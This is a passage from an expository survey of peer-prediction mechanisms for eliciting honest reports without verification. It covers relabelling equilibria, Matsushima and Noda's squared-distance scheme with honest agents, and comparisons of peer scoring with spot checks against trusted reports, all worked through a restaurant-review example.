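No strategy can earn more than 0.18, and only truth and swapped labels earn that much. The partly truthful equilibria also disappear, because for any b above zero the diner does best with a = 1, which is the truth. The remaining equilibria are truth, the swap, and those in which both diners ignore their meals and earn nothing.

The payment also rewards effort. A diner who ignores her food and always says "good" earns 0.50 against a truthful peer under the agreement payment, and nothing under the difference payment. If paying attention to a meal costs her the equivalent of a dollar, the site has to multiply the payments by at least 5.6 for honest work to leave her better off than always saying "good".

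With more than two possible answers, paying only for exact matches can reward a lie. Suppose that 40% of meals are bad, 30% good and 30% excellent, and that after a good meal, the chance that another diner's meal was good rises from 0.30 to 0.37, while the chance that it was excellent rises from 0.30 to 0.43. If her peer is truthful, the diner gains 0.07 over chance by saying "good" and 0.13 by saying "excellent", so she exaggerates. Shnayder and colleagues extended the difference payment to such cases by counting two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would produce. Here "good" agrees with both "good" and "excellent", so the diner no longer gains by exaggerating. The drawback is that diners who call every good meal excellent earn as much as truthful ones, which is why the scheme is informed-truthful and not strongly truthful. The designer also has to know,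 or learn from the reports, which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance.

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, explain that multi-task payments require the tasks to be alike and each agent to use the same strategy on all of them. That is reasonable for labeling images or grading essays, but not for a survey whose questions have little in common. The payments can also fail when an agent knows more than she reports. For example, a reviewer may like a paper but know that its topic is unpopular. The scheme estimates how reviewers' ratings are related from papers on all topics, so she can expect it to predict her colleagues' ratings wrongly for this one.

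### Three agents and one question

Schoenebeck and Yu's own method, **Differential Peer Prediction**, needs one question and three agents, whose tastes may differ considerably. Their example is three friends who watch a political debate and judge the winner by different criteria. One agent, the expert, forecasts what another, the target, will report. The expert then learns what the third agent, the source, reported, and forecasts the target's report again.

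In the restaurant, an expert who had a good meal first gives a probability of 0.68 that the target will say "good". The expert raises this to 0.76 if the source says "good" and lowers it to 0.50 if the source says "bad". In one version of the method, the source earns the improvement in the expert's logarithmic score. If the others are truthful, a truthful source earns 0.034 on average, and a source who swaps the labels loses 0.119 because her reports make the expert's forecasts worse. If the target always says "good", the expert is certain from the start, so the source cannot improve the forecast and earns nothing.

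The other version pays the target the logarithm of the probability that the expert's second forecast gave to her report, minus the logarithm of the probability that the first forecast gave to it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of those two probabilities equals the probability of the source's report given both the expert's signal and the target's report, divided by its probability given the expert's signal alone. The target cannot affect the divisor, so her payment works like a logarithmic score for forecasting the source's report. Such a score rewards honesty, even when the expert expects a different answer from her.

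Truth is a strict equilibrium in both versions, and with the logarithmic score the three agents together earn more from it than from any other equilibrium except those that only relabel the signals. The proof uses **information monotonicity**, which means that agents cannot make their reports more informative about one another by processing their signals first, for example by giving two signals the same label. A payment that measures this information is therefore highest when the agents lose none of it. Swapping labels also loses none, since anyone who knows about the swap can undo it.

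The method needs an expert who can forecast well and a way to show her the source's report between her two forecasts. Schoenebeck and Yu note that a single round is possible if the designer asks somewhat more complicated questions.

Kong and Schoenebeck's *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* uses the same principle in its Disagreement Mechanism. Each diner reports her meal and a forecast of the other reports. The site splits the diners into two groups, pays each group for accurate forecasts and for giving the same forecast as others with the same report, and subtracts what the other group earned, so these payments add up to zero. Every diner also receives an extra payment that depends only on two other diners. If those two give different reports, the payment increases with the difference between their forecasts. If they give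 the same report with different forecasts, it is negative. In the restaurant, truthful diners average 0.043 from this extra payment, while diners who always say "good" all make the same forecast and earn nothing from it.

As in the scheme with fines, a payment that depends only on others doesn't change a diner's best report. The guarantee covers equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. A small group can earn more than truthful diners if each member always gives a different answer, though the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

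### Why a designer who does not know the prior cannot rule out relabelling

In all of these schemes that work without the prior, relabelling pays the same as telling the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this is unavoidable by comparing situations that no scheme can distinguish.

Suppose that 65% of meals in Eastville are good, as in Miller and colleagues' example. Westville is its mirror image, with good and bad exchanged throughout, so 65% of meals there are bad. If diners in Eastville swap the labels and diners in Westville tell the truth, the reports from the two towns have the same probabilities. An Eastville diner who had a good meal says "bad" and expects the same reports from others as a Westville diner who had a bad meal and says so. Since payments depend only on reports, any given report earns these two diners the same on average.

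If truth is a strict equilibrium in Westville, the swap is a strict equilibrium in Eastville. A scheme that makes truth a strict equilibrium under every prior therefore does the same for the swap. The swap in Eastville also pays exactly what truth pays in Westville.

Now suppose that some scheme made truth pay strictly more than the swap in every town. Then

truth in Eastville > swap in Eastville = truth in Westville > swap in Westville = truth in Eastville

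Truth in Eastville would have to pay more than itself, which is impossible. With more than two labels, a longer chain of comparisons leads to the same contradiction. For example, if diners using a three-point scale report each label as the next one up, and the top label as the bottom one, three such shifts lead back to the original town.

Kong and Schoenebeck therefore conclude that every relabelling pays at least as much as the truth under at least one prior. Truth can still pay more in a particular town, but not in every town. Asking for forecasts as well as reports does not help, because diners can swap the labels in their forecasts too.

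The proof fails if the designer knows which town she is in, as Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck assume. But the restaurant is its own mirror image, so even that knowledge does not help her there. She needs something that links the words to the meals, such as a trusted report or a truthful agent.

Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabelling as unnatural and risky, because it needs extreme coordination. It also takes as much effort as reporting truthfully, since diners who swap labels still have to judge their meals. With two labels there is only one swap to agree on, but a ten-point scale has 3,628,799 relabellings besides the truth.

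### What agents must do for the best pay to matter

These comparisons help the designer only if agents settle on the equilibrium that pays them best. To do that, they have to know roughly what each equilibrium pays and move to the best one together, since by definition no agent gains by being the only one to leave an equilibrium.

Suppose all diners always say "good" under the difference payment. They earn nothing, though each would earn 0.18 if they all told the truth. But a diner who switches to the truth alone still earns nothing, because her peers' reports don't depend on their meals. If judging her food takes any effort, she is worse off. In the scheme with fines, a customer among raters who always say "bad" loses more by truthfully reporting a good experience. She gives up the payment of 1 for matching, and she still pays the fine because the others' reports are all the same.

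The case for the view is strongest when agents can talk before they see their signals, as workers on an online forum might. Jurca and Faltings imagine a public blog that tells everyone which strategy pays best. If truth pays best, the blog will recommend truth. But agents who can organize well enough to find the best equilibrium may also be able to collude and share their earnings. If they all do so, they will choose whichever reports earn the most in total, and Jurca and Faltings point out that no payment scheme can then induce honesty. Agents may also coordinate on something other than the signal the designer wants, such as a restaurant's name or the length of an essay, which the fourth view addresses.

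## The third view: a possible truthful agent can leave truth as the only equilibrium

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no scheme can favor truth over swapped labels in every town if all diners care only about their payment. A diner who calls a good meal good, whatever the others do, restores the connection between the words and the meals. On the third view, her effect is the same even if she is absent, as long as the others cannot rule out her presence.

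*Epistemological Mechanism Design* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) takes this argument furthest. Its agents all know the fact that the buyer wants to learn, unlike diners, whose meals vary. For example, the site might want to know whether the restaurant opened last Monday, and two neighbors both saw that it did. One intended application is a blockchain contract, a program that pays out automatically when some event happens. The program cannot observe the event, so it depends on people to report it.

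Each neighbor reports a probability that the restaurant was open, although she knows the answer. If one reports x and the other y, each receives

−[(x − y)² + ((1 − x) − (1 − y))²] = −2(x − y)²

The two terms compare the probabilities that the neighbors gave to "open" and to "closed". The penalty is zero for equal reports and 2 per neighbor for opposite reports. A fixed fee can again cover these penalties. With more than two agents, each agent pays the sum of these penalties over all her peers.

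If the neighbors are sure that both of them are selfish, any report they share is an equilibrium, whether it is 1, 0 or 0.37. No other payment scheme would make truth the only equilibrium, because a dollar is worth the same to a selfish neighbor whether or not the restaurant opened, so the same sets of reports are equilibria in both cases.

### The best reply when one neighbor in a hundred is truthful

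In the simplest case, each neighbor is a truthful agent with probability ε and then reports 1. Selfish neighbors report x. A selfish neighbor who reports m expects

−2[(1 − ε)(m − x)² + ε(m − 1)²]

which is highest when m equals the average report she expects from her peer:

m = (1 − ε)x + ε

In an equilibrium her best reply must be x, so εx = ε and x = 1. Truth is therefore the only equilibrium for any ε above zero.

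The incentive to move toward the truth can be very weak. Each round of best replies removes only a share ε of the remaining distance to the truth. With ε = 0.01 and selfish neighbors who start at x = 0, the first replies are 0.01, 0.0199 and 0.0297, and it takes 459 rounds to come within 0.01 of the truth. The first step raises a neighbor's expected payment from −0.02 to −0.0198, a gain of 2ε² = 0.0002. To make that step worth one cent, the site would have to multiply the payments by 50, and two neighbors who contradicted each other would then lose $100 each. A neighbor who expects selfish peers to report 0 would lower her expected payment from −0.02 to −1.98 by going straight to the truth.

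The table shows how much depends on ε. The last column assumes that neighbors don't change their reports for a gain below 0.0001, or 1/20,000 of the largest penalty.

| Truthful share ε | Gain from the first step | Rounds to come within 0.01 of the truth | Report at which neighbors stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 4,603 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 459 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 44 | 0.94 |

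The number of exact equilibria drops from infinitely many to one as soon as ε is above zero, but the incentives change only gradually. When the truthful share is one in a thousand, neighbors who ignore such small gains can still settle on any shared report, just as they could with no truthful agents.

The neighbors report only once, so the rounds are steps of reasoning. Whatever a selfish neighbor believes about selfish peers, her best report is at least 0.01. If she knows that her peer has worked this out too, her best report is at least 0.0199, and so on. After three steps, she can conclude only that she should report at least about 0.03. To confidently rule out reports much below 0.99, she would need to trust that her peer will reason through hundreds of steps, and that her peer trusts her to do the same.

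This applies only to neighbors who expect a lie, since those who expect the truth have no reason to change. Matsushima and Noda regard truth as the natural focal point and conclude that coordinating on a lie is difficult if agents believe others to be honest by default. A small ε is therefore much better at making a lie slightly unstable than at getting agents to abandon a lie they have already settled on.

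### Agents who are only slightly honest

Instead of truthful agents, Matsushima and Noda's theorem uses honest agents who want money too but feel some guilt when a lie earns them more. In one of their examples, guilt lowers an honest agent's payoff by λ times the probability that her report puts on false answers. With the payment above, her best report then puts λ/4 more probability on the truth than she expects from her peer on average, up to a maximum of 1. A selfish agent's best report matches the average she expects. If every agent is honest with the same small probability, selfish agents can't match the average with any report below 1, because the honest agents' higher reports would raise the average above theirs.

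The preference for honesty can be as small as one likes, but a smaller preference again makes convergence slower. Suppose λ is 0.02, one percent of the largest penalty, and one neighbor in a hundred is honest. Each round then raises the average report by 0.00005, and selfish neighbors who start at 0 need about 19,800 rounds to come within 0.01 of the truth.

Larger payments do not fully solve this problem. They make each step worth more to a selfish agent, but they also make a fixed amount of guilt matter less. If the site multiplies the payments by 50, an honest neighbor's report exceeds the average by only a fiftieth as much as before. Truthful agents, who ignore payments, are not affected. Matsushima and Noda also warn that if payments are too small, agents may not take the scheme seriously and may stop caring about honesty. They suggest choosing a scale at which honesty outweighs other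 motives.

### Doubt several levels up

Neither neighbor has to think that the other may be honest. Something is **mutual knowledge** if everyone knows it, and **common knowledge** if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the site writes to each neighbor separately that both are selfish, they both know it, but neither knows whether the other received a letter. If the site tells them together in one room, it becomes common knowledge.

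Matsushima and Noda prove that truth is the only equilibrium under the squared-distance payment if and only if it is never common knowledge that all agents are selfish. It can still be mutual knowledge that they are all selfish.

A small example shows how this works. A neighbor can be one of four types:

| Type | Motive | Whom she expects to face |
|---|---|---|
| A | Honest | B |
| B | Selfish | A or C, equally likely |
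| C | Selfish | B or D, equally likely |
| D | Selfish | C |

Suppose the two neighbors are in fact C and D. Both are selfish, and each knows the other is selfish. But C thinks her peer may be B, and B would think her own peer may be the honest A. So C can't be sure her peer knows they are both selfish.

Types A, B, C and D report a, b, c and d. D expects to face C, so d = c. C reports the average of b and d, so c = b. B reports the average of a and c, so b = a. All four reports are therefore equal. But A reports more than B unless B reports 1, so all four types report 1.

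The gains shrink quickly at each further level. Suppose that each selfish type assigns a 1% chance to meeting the type one step closer to A, that A always reports 1, and that the others start at 0. B first moves to 0.01, C to 0.0001, and D to 0.000001. D gains two trillionths of a unit from that move, too little to notice for an agent who makes any rounding error.

Matsushima and Noda compare their result with Rubinstein's 1989 email game, in which a slight lack of common knowledge keeps two players from the outcome both would prefer, whereas in their mechanism it leads players to the outcome the designer wants. Both results depend on players distinguishing "almost common knowledge" from common knowledge and acting on the difference.

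### The proof

The proof generalizes the example to any number of agents and types. For any equilibrium, let α be the lowest probability with which any type of any agent reports truthfully, and suppose that α is below 1.

An honest type reports more than the average she expects from the others, unless she already reports 1. Since nobody reports less than α, an honest type cannot report α, so every type who does is selfish.

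A selfish type reports exactly the average she expects. Suppose the lowest report is α < 1 and she reports α. Then everyone she considers possible must also report α. Only selfish types report α, so she is certain that the others are selfish. The same reasoning applies to each of them, so she is also certain that they are certain of this. Repeating the step shows that it is common knowledge among these types that all agents are selfish. If such common knowledge is ruled out, α must be 1, and everyone tells the truth.

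Conversely, suppose some types have common knowledge that all agents are selfish. These types can all report the same lie. Each expects to match the others exactly, so none can gain by changing her report, whatever the remaining types do.

The proof also covers agents who randomize. With a squared penalty, an agent has a single best report against any mixture of reports, so the neighbors do not randomize in any equilibrium. The theorem does not conflict with Waggoner and Chen's result on uninformative equilibria, because that result applies only when all respondents are selfish.

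The agents need not know who else is taking part. Some of the people the site asks may have been away on Monday and give no report. Truth is still the only equilibrium if each person who saw the restaurant thinks there may be another witness, and if it is never common knowledge among these witnesses that everyone who reports is selfish. A selfish neighbor who was the only witness will then tell the truth, because she does not know that nobody else can contradict her.

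For the same reason, Matsushima and Noda advise a designer to recruit many agents from varied backgrounds. A selfish agent who thinks all the others are like her is more likely to assume that everyone is selfish.

### When some agents like to lie

The theorem allows for only two motives, money and honesty. Matsushima and Noda cite experiments in which people gave up money instead of lying as evidence for the honesty motive. They acknowledge that some people may always lie or always give the same answer, but argue that reports will still end up near the truth if such motives matter less than honesty.

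The simple model shows what this requires. Suppose that a share ε of neighbors is truthful, a share η always reports the opposite of the truth, and the rest are selfish. In equilibrium, x = (1 − ε − η)x + ε, so

x = ε / (ε + η)

Selfish neighbors' reports depend on the ratio of truthful agents to liars, even when both are rare. With 1% truthful agents, selfish neighbors report 0.83 if there are 0.2% liars and 0.33 if there are 2%, so a designer who accepts the likelier answer is right in the first case and wrong in the second. If liars are the only people with motives other than money, everyone reporting the lie becomes the unique equilibrium, by the same reasoning that otherwise makes truth unique.

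Agents who always say "open" do less damage than habitual liars. If they are as common as truthful agents, selfish neighbors report 1 when the restaurant was open and 0.5 when it was closed, so a designer who knows about this habit can still tell the two cases apart. She can't if habitual liars are as common as truthful agents, because selfish neighbors then report 0.5 in both cases.

The payment scheme also requires that agents can adjust their reports by tiny amounts. If the neighbors could answer only "open" or "closed", a 1% chance of meeting a truthful agent would not change a selfish neighbor's answer. The proof also assumes that everyone has seen the same thing. For agents with noisy private signals, Matsushima and Noda need a different payment rule with several rounds of reports.

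### Small doubts and slight honesty in earlier work

The idea that a small doubt about one player can change how everyone plays is much older than its use for eliciting information. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applied it to a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the number of rounds is fixed and both players are known to be rational, they defect in the last round, so they also defect in the one before, and so on back to the first.

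Now suppose that one player thinks there is a small chance δ that the other is bound to play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. If the other player is in fact rational, she has a reason to play tit for tat anyway, because her first departure from it would reveal that she isn't bound to it, and both players would defect from then on. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating against a defector. With δ = 0.01, the proof guarantees that she plays tit for tat as long as more than 702 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

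They also consider doubt about what the other player knows. In one example, it is nearly certain that the first player is not bound to tit for tat, that the second player knows this, and that the first player knows that the second knows. The second player is unsure only about this last point, and that uncertainty is enough to sustain cooperation until near the end of the game.

But some kinds of doubt leave more than one outcome possible. If the players are unsure only about each other's payoffs, each thinking the other may enjoy mutual cooperation, Kreps and colleagues find some equilibria with long cooperation and others without it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* considers players who are slightly unsure how many rounds they will play. This makes almost any outcome possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure alone. Matsushima and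 Noda's result therefore depends on what the agents are unsure about, and on a payment that makes each of them follow the others' average.

A separate line of work directly uses agents' slight preference for honesty. Economists who study implementation ask whether a planner can design a game whose equilibria all lead to the outcome she wants when the players know something she does not. Matsushima's *Honesty-Proof Implementation* (2002) was an early attempt to use a near-zero cost of lying. His *Role of honesty in full implementation* (2008) assumes that all agents dislike lies that bring them no benefit and go against the planner's intention, and shows that even a weak dislike removes unwanted equilibria.

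Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, need only one **partially honest** agent, meaning one who prefers to tell the truth whenever it leads to an outcome at least as good for her as a lie would. In their game, at least three agents each name a state of the world, an outcome and a whole number. If all or all but one name the same state and the same outcome, and that outcome suits the state, it is chosen. Otherwise, the agent who named the highest number chooses the outcome.

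If everyone names the same false state, no single agent can change the outcome. The partially honest agent therefore loses nothing by switching to the truth, and she does, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. This works for any rule that accepts an outcome whenever all agents but one rank it first. It still works if one particular agent is partially honest with any positive probability, and the planner does not have to know which agent it is. Critics of the game object that an agent who wants to win the contest has no best choice, because she could always name a higher number. Dutta and Sen avoid the contest for some economic settings, but there they assume that all agents are partially honest.

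Partial honesty would not help under the agreement payment, because a diner whose peers all say "good" would lose a dollar by reporting a bad meal. In Dutta and Sen's game, a single agent's report does not affect the outcome, so a partially honest agent loses nothing by telling the truth. *Treading a fine line* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2017) examines whether the result survives weaker notions of truth-telling. For example, a person may care about being honest about her own preferences but not about everyone else's, and a report of the whole state includes both.

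*Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) describes a method that needs only two players and no contest. Applied to the restaurant, it would pay the second neighbor a flat fee and fine the first neighbor if her report differs from his. Since the second neighbor's report does not affect his payment, even a slight preference for honesty leads him to tell the truth. The first neighbor then has to tell the truth or pay the fine.

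This takes two steps of reasoning instead of 459, and the first neighbor stands to lose the whole fine instead of 0.0002. She only has to know that her peer will not act against his own preferences. But the designer has to choose a second neighbor who prefers honesty. If there is only a 1% chance that he does, he is most likely indifferent, and the first neighbor has to guess what he will say. Matsushima and Noda's scheme works in principle without knowing who prefers honesty, but only with weak incentives.

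*Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions* (Matsushima, 2021) extends the theorem to agents who care about what the planner does with their reports. Suppose the city will penalize the restaurant if it opened on Monday, and three neighbors want it penalized whether or not it did. Each neighbor reports a probability, as before, and then a one-word reference answer. She also gives the same kind of one-word answer in each of many more rounds, say a hundred. The city picks one of the hundred rounds at random and follows the majority in it.

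The city fines a neighbor if her reference answer differs from what another neighbor reported at first. It also fines whoever is first to depart from her own reference answer, and charges a small amount for any other departure. A lie in any one round affects the decision with a probability of at most 1 in 100. With enough rounds, that effect is worth less to a neighbor than the fine for lying first, so nobody lies in the first round or, by the same argument, in any later one. The fines can be small. But the reference answers are true only if the first reports are, and the first reports are true because of the squared-distance payment, which still gives only tiny gains at each step.

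## The fourth view: compare reports with trusted ones and leave peers out

The schemes so far all score a diner against other diners. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue that a designer who can get a few trusted reports should score people only against those. They object that peers can agree with one another about things the buyer does not care about.

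### Cheap shared cues

Students grading an essay can all see at a glance how long it is and how many spelling mistakes it has. If they all grade by length, their grades match more often than if they had read the essay, and they save time. Diners can likewise judge a restaurant by its decor, and film reviewers can judge a film by its trailer.

The difference payment, which pays nothing to diners who always say "good", does not prevent this. Suppose that half of all restaurants have white tablecloths, regardless of the food, and that every diner says "good" when she sees one and "bad" when she doesn't. Two diners then always match on a shared restaurant and match half the time on unshared ones, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, compared with 0.18 for truthful diners. Students in a large class may not all pick the same cue, but Gao and colleagues note in a later summary that students who each combine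 several superficial cues could still arrive at similar grades.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every universal scheme, one that bases payments only on reports, works for any group of three or more agents, and does not require the designer to know how signals are distributed. No such scheme can guarantee that truth is **Pareto dominant**, meaning that every agent does at least as well under truth as under any other equilibrium.

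The proof uses the fact that a universal scheme's payments depend only on patterns in the reports, not on their subject. Suppose diners' impressions of the decor follow the same pattern as their meals, so that two diners at the same restaurant agree about the decor with probability 0.68. If truthful reports about meals are an equilibrium, so are reports about decor, and they pay the same. But judging the decor takes no effort, so every diner is better off reporting on it. Truth can be Pareto dominant only if the signal the buyer wants happens to pay enough more than every signal that takes less effort to make up for the difference. The relabelling proof relied on a similar comparison, but diners who swap labels still have to eat the meals they report on.

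The theorem does not cover designers who know the prior. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck propose fines for unanimous reports. In the example with 22 customers, reporting a cue that everyone reads identically would then earn less than reporting the truth, because the customers would pay the fine every time. Reporting a cue that they occasionally misread would still earn more than the truth. If half the products come in neat packaging and each customer judges the packaging correctly 95% of the time, reporting on the packaging earns about 0.52 after fines, compared with 0.43 for the truth.

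### Two ways to use a trusted report

Gao and colleagues compare two schemes in which the site obtains a trusted report with probability p and pays the diner for agreeing with it. Otherwise, the hybrid scheme pays her by comparing her report with a peer's, while the simple scheme pays her a flat amount. The simple scheme can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy because a diner's pay doesn't depend on other diners.

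The hybrid scheme needs more checks than the scheme that leaves peers out, even though it also uses the peers' information. Suppose the site sends an inspector whose meals vary just as other diners' meals do, and pays a dollar for matching her. A truthful diner matches the inspector with probability 0.68, and a diner who reports on the tablecloths matches her half the time. The table gives the share of reports the site must check so that truthful reporting pays at least as much as reporting on the tablecloths. The figures for the hybrid scheme are the same whether the site gives unchecked diners the agreement payment or the difference payment.

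| Cost of paying attention to the meal | Simple scheme | Hybrid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Any share above zero | 64% |
| $0.036 | 20% | 71% |
| $0.09 | 50% | 82% |
| $0.18 | 100% | 100% |

In the simple scheme, the checks only have to make up for the diner's effort. In the hybrid scheme, they also have to outweigh the 0.32 that diners gain from one another by agreeing on the tablecloths. Gao and colleagues prove that the simple scheme needs no more checks than the hybrid one if, without checks or effort costs, reporting the cue is an equilibrium and pays at least as much as reporting the truth. They verify these conditions for the agreement payment, the difference payment and its extensions, and several schemes that also ask for forecasts, including the 2012 schemes of Witkowski and Parkes. They leave out the method of Miller and colleagues and other schemes that need the prior, as well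 as the Bayesian Truth Serum, which needs a very large group.

The result depends on what the designer wants. The hybrid scheme needs more checks if the truthful equilibrium must pay more than every other, as the second view requires. On the first view, it needs no checks in this example, because a diner who expects truthful peers gains 0.18 by paying attention whether or not the site checks her.

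Gao and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the same cue, that agents are risk-neutral, and that trusted reports are unbiased, though they may be noisy. The designer counts only the cost of checking, because the rewards are grades, points or badges, which are free to give. The payment for matching a trusted report is fixed in advance.

### Rare checks with large payments

The designer can check as few reports as they like if the payment for a match can rise. Suppose the site checks a share q of reports, pays 1/q dollars for a match with the inspector and pays nothing otherwise. For any q, a truthful diner expects q × 0.68 × 1/q = 0.68 dollars, and a liar expects 0.32 dollars. But if q is 0.05, the site has to pay $20 for each match. Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, compare this with public transport, where the fine for traveling without a ticket has to be very high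 if inspectors seldom check.

This is expensive when payments cannot go below zero. If paying attention costs a diner one dollar, the expected reward for a match has to be $5.56, because attention raises her chance of a match by only 0.18. A truthful diner then receives $3.78 on average, and with q at 0.05 each match pays $111. The site could cut the average payment to one dollar by charging $2.78 for every review, but then 97% of truthful diners would lose money. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives an example in which a requester has to pay each worker $100 for effort worth $10.

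Large prizes also give the site a reason to cheat, since it saves $111 whenever it conceals a match. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) studies a similar problem for a firm that monitors workers by comparing their messages. The firm does best to monitor with an arbitrarily small probability if it can commit to revealing the other workers' messages truthfully, but it has to monitor more often if it can hide them.

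Risk aversion further weakens the incentive that rare prizes provide. Suppose a diner values a payment at its square root, so that $400 is worth 20 times as much to her as $1. If the site checks every report and pays $1 per match, noticing her food is worth 0.18 to her. If it checks 5% of reports and pays $20 per match, noticing is worth only 0.04. To restore the original incentive, the site would have to pay $400 per match, which would raise its average payment to a truthful diner from $0.68 to $13.60. Rare checks give her no new reason to lie, because lying still gives her a smaller chance of the prize than the truth does, but they give her less reason to notice her food.

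Rewards in points or grades have an upper limit too. A teacher cannot make one checked review worth twenty times the course grade, so in a classroom the number of checks matters as much as Gao and colleagues assume.

### Trusted reporters who make mistakes

Random mistakes by the trusted reporter weaken the incentive but don't reverse it. If the inspector records the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a truthful diner matches her with probability 0.644 instead of 0.68. The gain from paying attention falls from 0.18 to 0.144, so the simple scheme needs 25% more checks.

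A biased inspector can make lying profitable. Suppose she is lenient and records half of her bad meals as good. A diner who had a bad meal then expects her to say "good" with probability 0.66, so she does better to say "good" too. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to score reports against a noisy stand-in for the truth if the designer knows its biases. Here the site could use these payments:

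| Diner's report | Inspector says "good" | Inspector says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | −1 |
| "bad" | 0 | 2 |

After a bad meal, a diner earns an average of 0.34 × $2 = $0.68 by telling the truth and $0.66 − $0.34 = $0.32 by lying, the same as with an unbiased inspector. The site can add a dollar to every payment so that none is negative. But to set the payments, it has to know how lenient the inspector is. If she judges restaurants by their tablecloths, comparing diners' reports with hers rewards them for doing the same.

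### Spot checks in classrooms

De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, studied CrowdGrader, a peer-grading tool that grades students partly on how well their reviews agree with the consensus. In one class of 83 students, the share who gave top marks to everything they reviewed rose to 60% by the thirteenth assignment. Careful reviewers received low review grades because they disagreed with the others.

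Their remedy is a hybrid scheme. The instructor grades some submissions, and students who reviewed any of those are scored against the instructor instead of their classmates. In their example, the five minutes a review takes are worth 0.0625 of a grade point to a student, because she could have spent them on her own homework. If she reports a grade that is one point off and the instructor checks it, she loses 0.25. Under the simple scheme, the chance p of a check has to satisfy 0.25p > 0.0625, so 25% is enough. Under the hybrid scheme, a student who reads the work still reports a grade close to that of her lazy classmates, because she will probably be scored against them. Reading gains her only 0.25p², so p has to be 50%. For 100 students who each review five submissions, the instructor has to grade 13 submissions under the hybrid scheme and 6 under the simple one.

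Before CrowdGrader allowed instructors and teaching assistants to grade submissions too, 24.3% of students gave top marks to everything they reviewed. On 31 assignments where instructors used the new option, 11.3% did. Instructors confirmed 73% of the top marks to within 10%, and De Alfaro and colleagues conclude from this that collusion effectively ceased. But the other 27% were too high by a wider margin, and instructors chose whether to use the option, so their classes may have differed in other ways.

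*Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a system closer to the simple scheme. A teaching assistant grades a randomly chosen assignment, then gives each student who reviewed it a mark out of ten for the quality of the review. Instructors can also focus checks on high grades, and assistants can pick out reviews that disagree. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

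The chance that a report is checked can also depend on its content. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) uses this to reduce teaching assistants' work, and pays students only when their reports are checked and match the trusted one. In Miller and colleagues' example, a disappointed customer lies if every match earns the same reward. Under this payment rule, the site can make honesty best for both satisfied and disappointed customers by checking "bad" reports between 1.2 and 2.4 times as often as "good" ones.

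### Replies from those who defend peers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply most directly to Gao and colleagues in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They object that Gao and colleagues fix the payment for a match, though a designer could raise it and check less, and add up payments task by task. Xu and colleagues instead rank workers by score and pay them by rank, as Zhang and Schoenebeck recommend. These tournaments never require negative payments and can buy the same effort for much less money. But they can reward a lie that lowers a worker's average score while making the score more variable. Zhang and Schoenebeck counter this by adding random noise to the scores.

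Xu and colleagues compare the two approaches by asking what share of tasks a designer would have to check to motivate workers as cheaply as a given peer scheme does. They simulated 50 workers who each label 50 of 500 tasks. When workers put in moderate effort, the agreement payment did better than checking 60% of the tasks, and an extension of the difference payment did almost as well as checking 50%. Peer schemes did much worse at low effort, because a careless peer's report is a poor standard for judging someone else's.

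These simulations assume that workers honestly report what they see and that their errors are independent, so they don't test what happens when workers base their reports on superficial cues that everyone can easily see. Xu and colleagues concede that such cues may still make a very strong case against peer schemes. For example, people who label answers from language models can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true, and labels based on how answers sound may encourage false ones.

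De Alfaro and colleagues doubt that students would coordinate on a cue, because students who would get low grades under an arbitrary rule would object to it, and CrowdGrader's records show no such collusion. The argument is persuasive for rules that students have to agree on in advance, but graders can drift towards rewarding length or neat formatting without any agreement.

Other defenders change the payments. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, assume that people who make an effort also know what those who don't would say, as a careful grader can guess what mark a hurried one would give. Their method asks people for both their own answer and the low-effort one, so the designer can pay for information beyond the cue. In the restaurant example, the site could apply the difference payment only among restaurants with the same kind of tablecloth. Diners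 who report on the tablecloths would then match as often on unshared restaurants as on shared ones, so they would earn nothing, while truthful diners would still earn 0.18. But the designer has to learn which cue people are using, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* calls the method a partial solution.

Goel and Faltings check a few workers and use their answers to evaluate the rest. Suppose the site has established that Ann judges restaurants correctly 80% of the time, and that Bob says "good" after 68% of her "good" reports and 32% of her "bad" ones. If x and y are the probabilities that Bob says "good" about a good and a bad restaurant, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.68 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.32, so x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, which makes Bob as accurate as Ann. His payment is his accuracy on good restaurants plus his accuracy on bad ones, minus 1, or 0.6. Always saying "good"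 would earn 0, and swapping the labels would earn −0.6. In a simulation, checks on 5 workers with 30 tasks were enough to start a chain of evaluations that scored hundreds of others, without larger payments.

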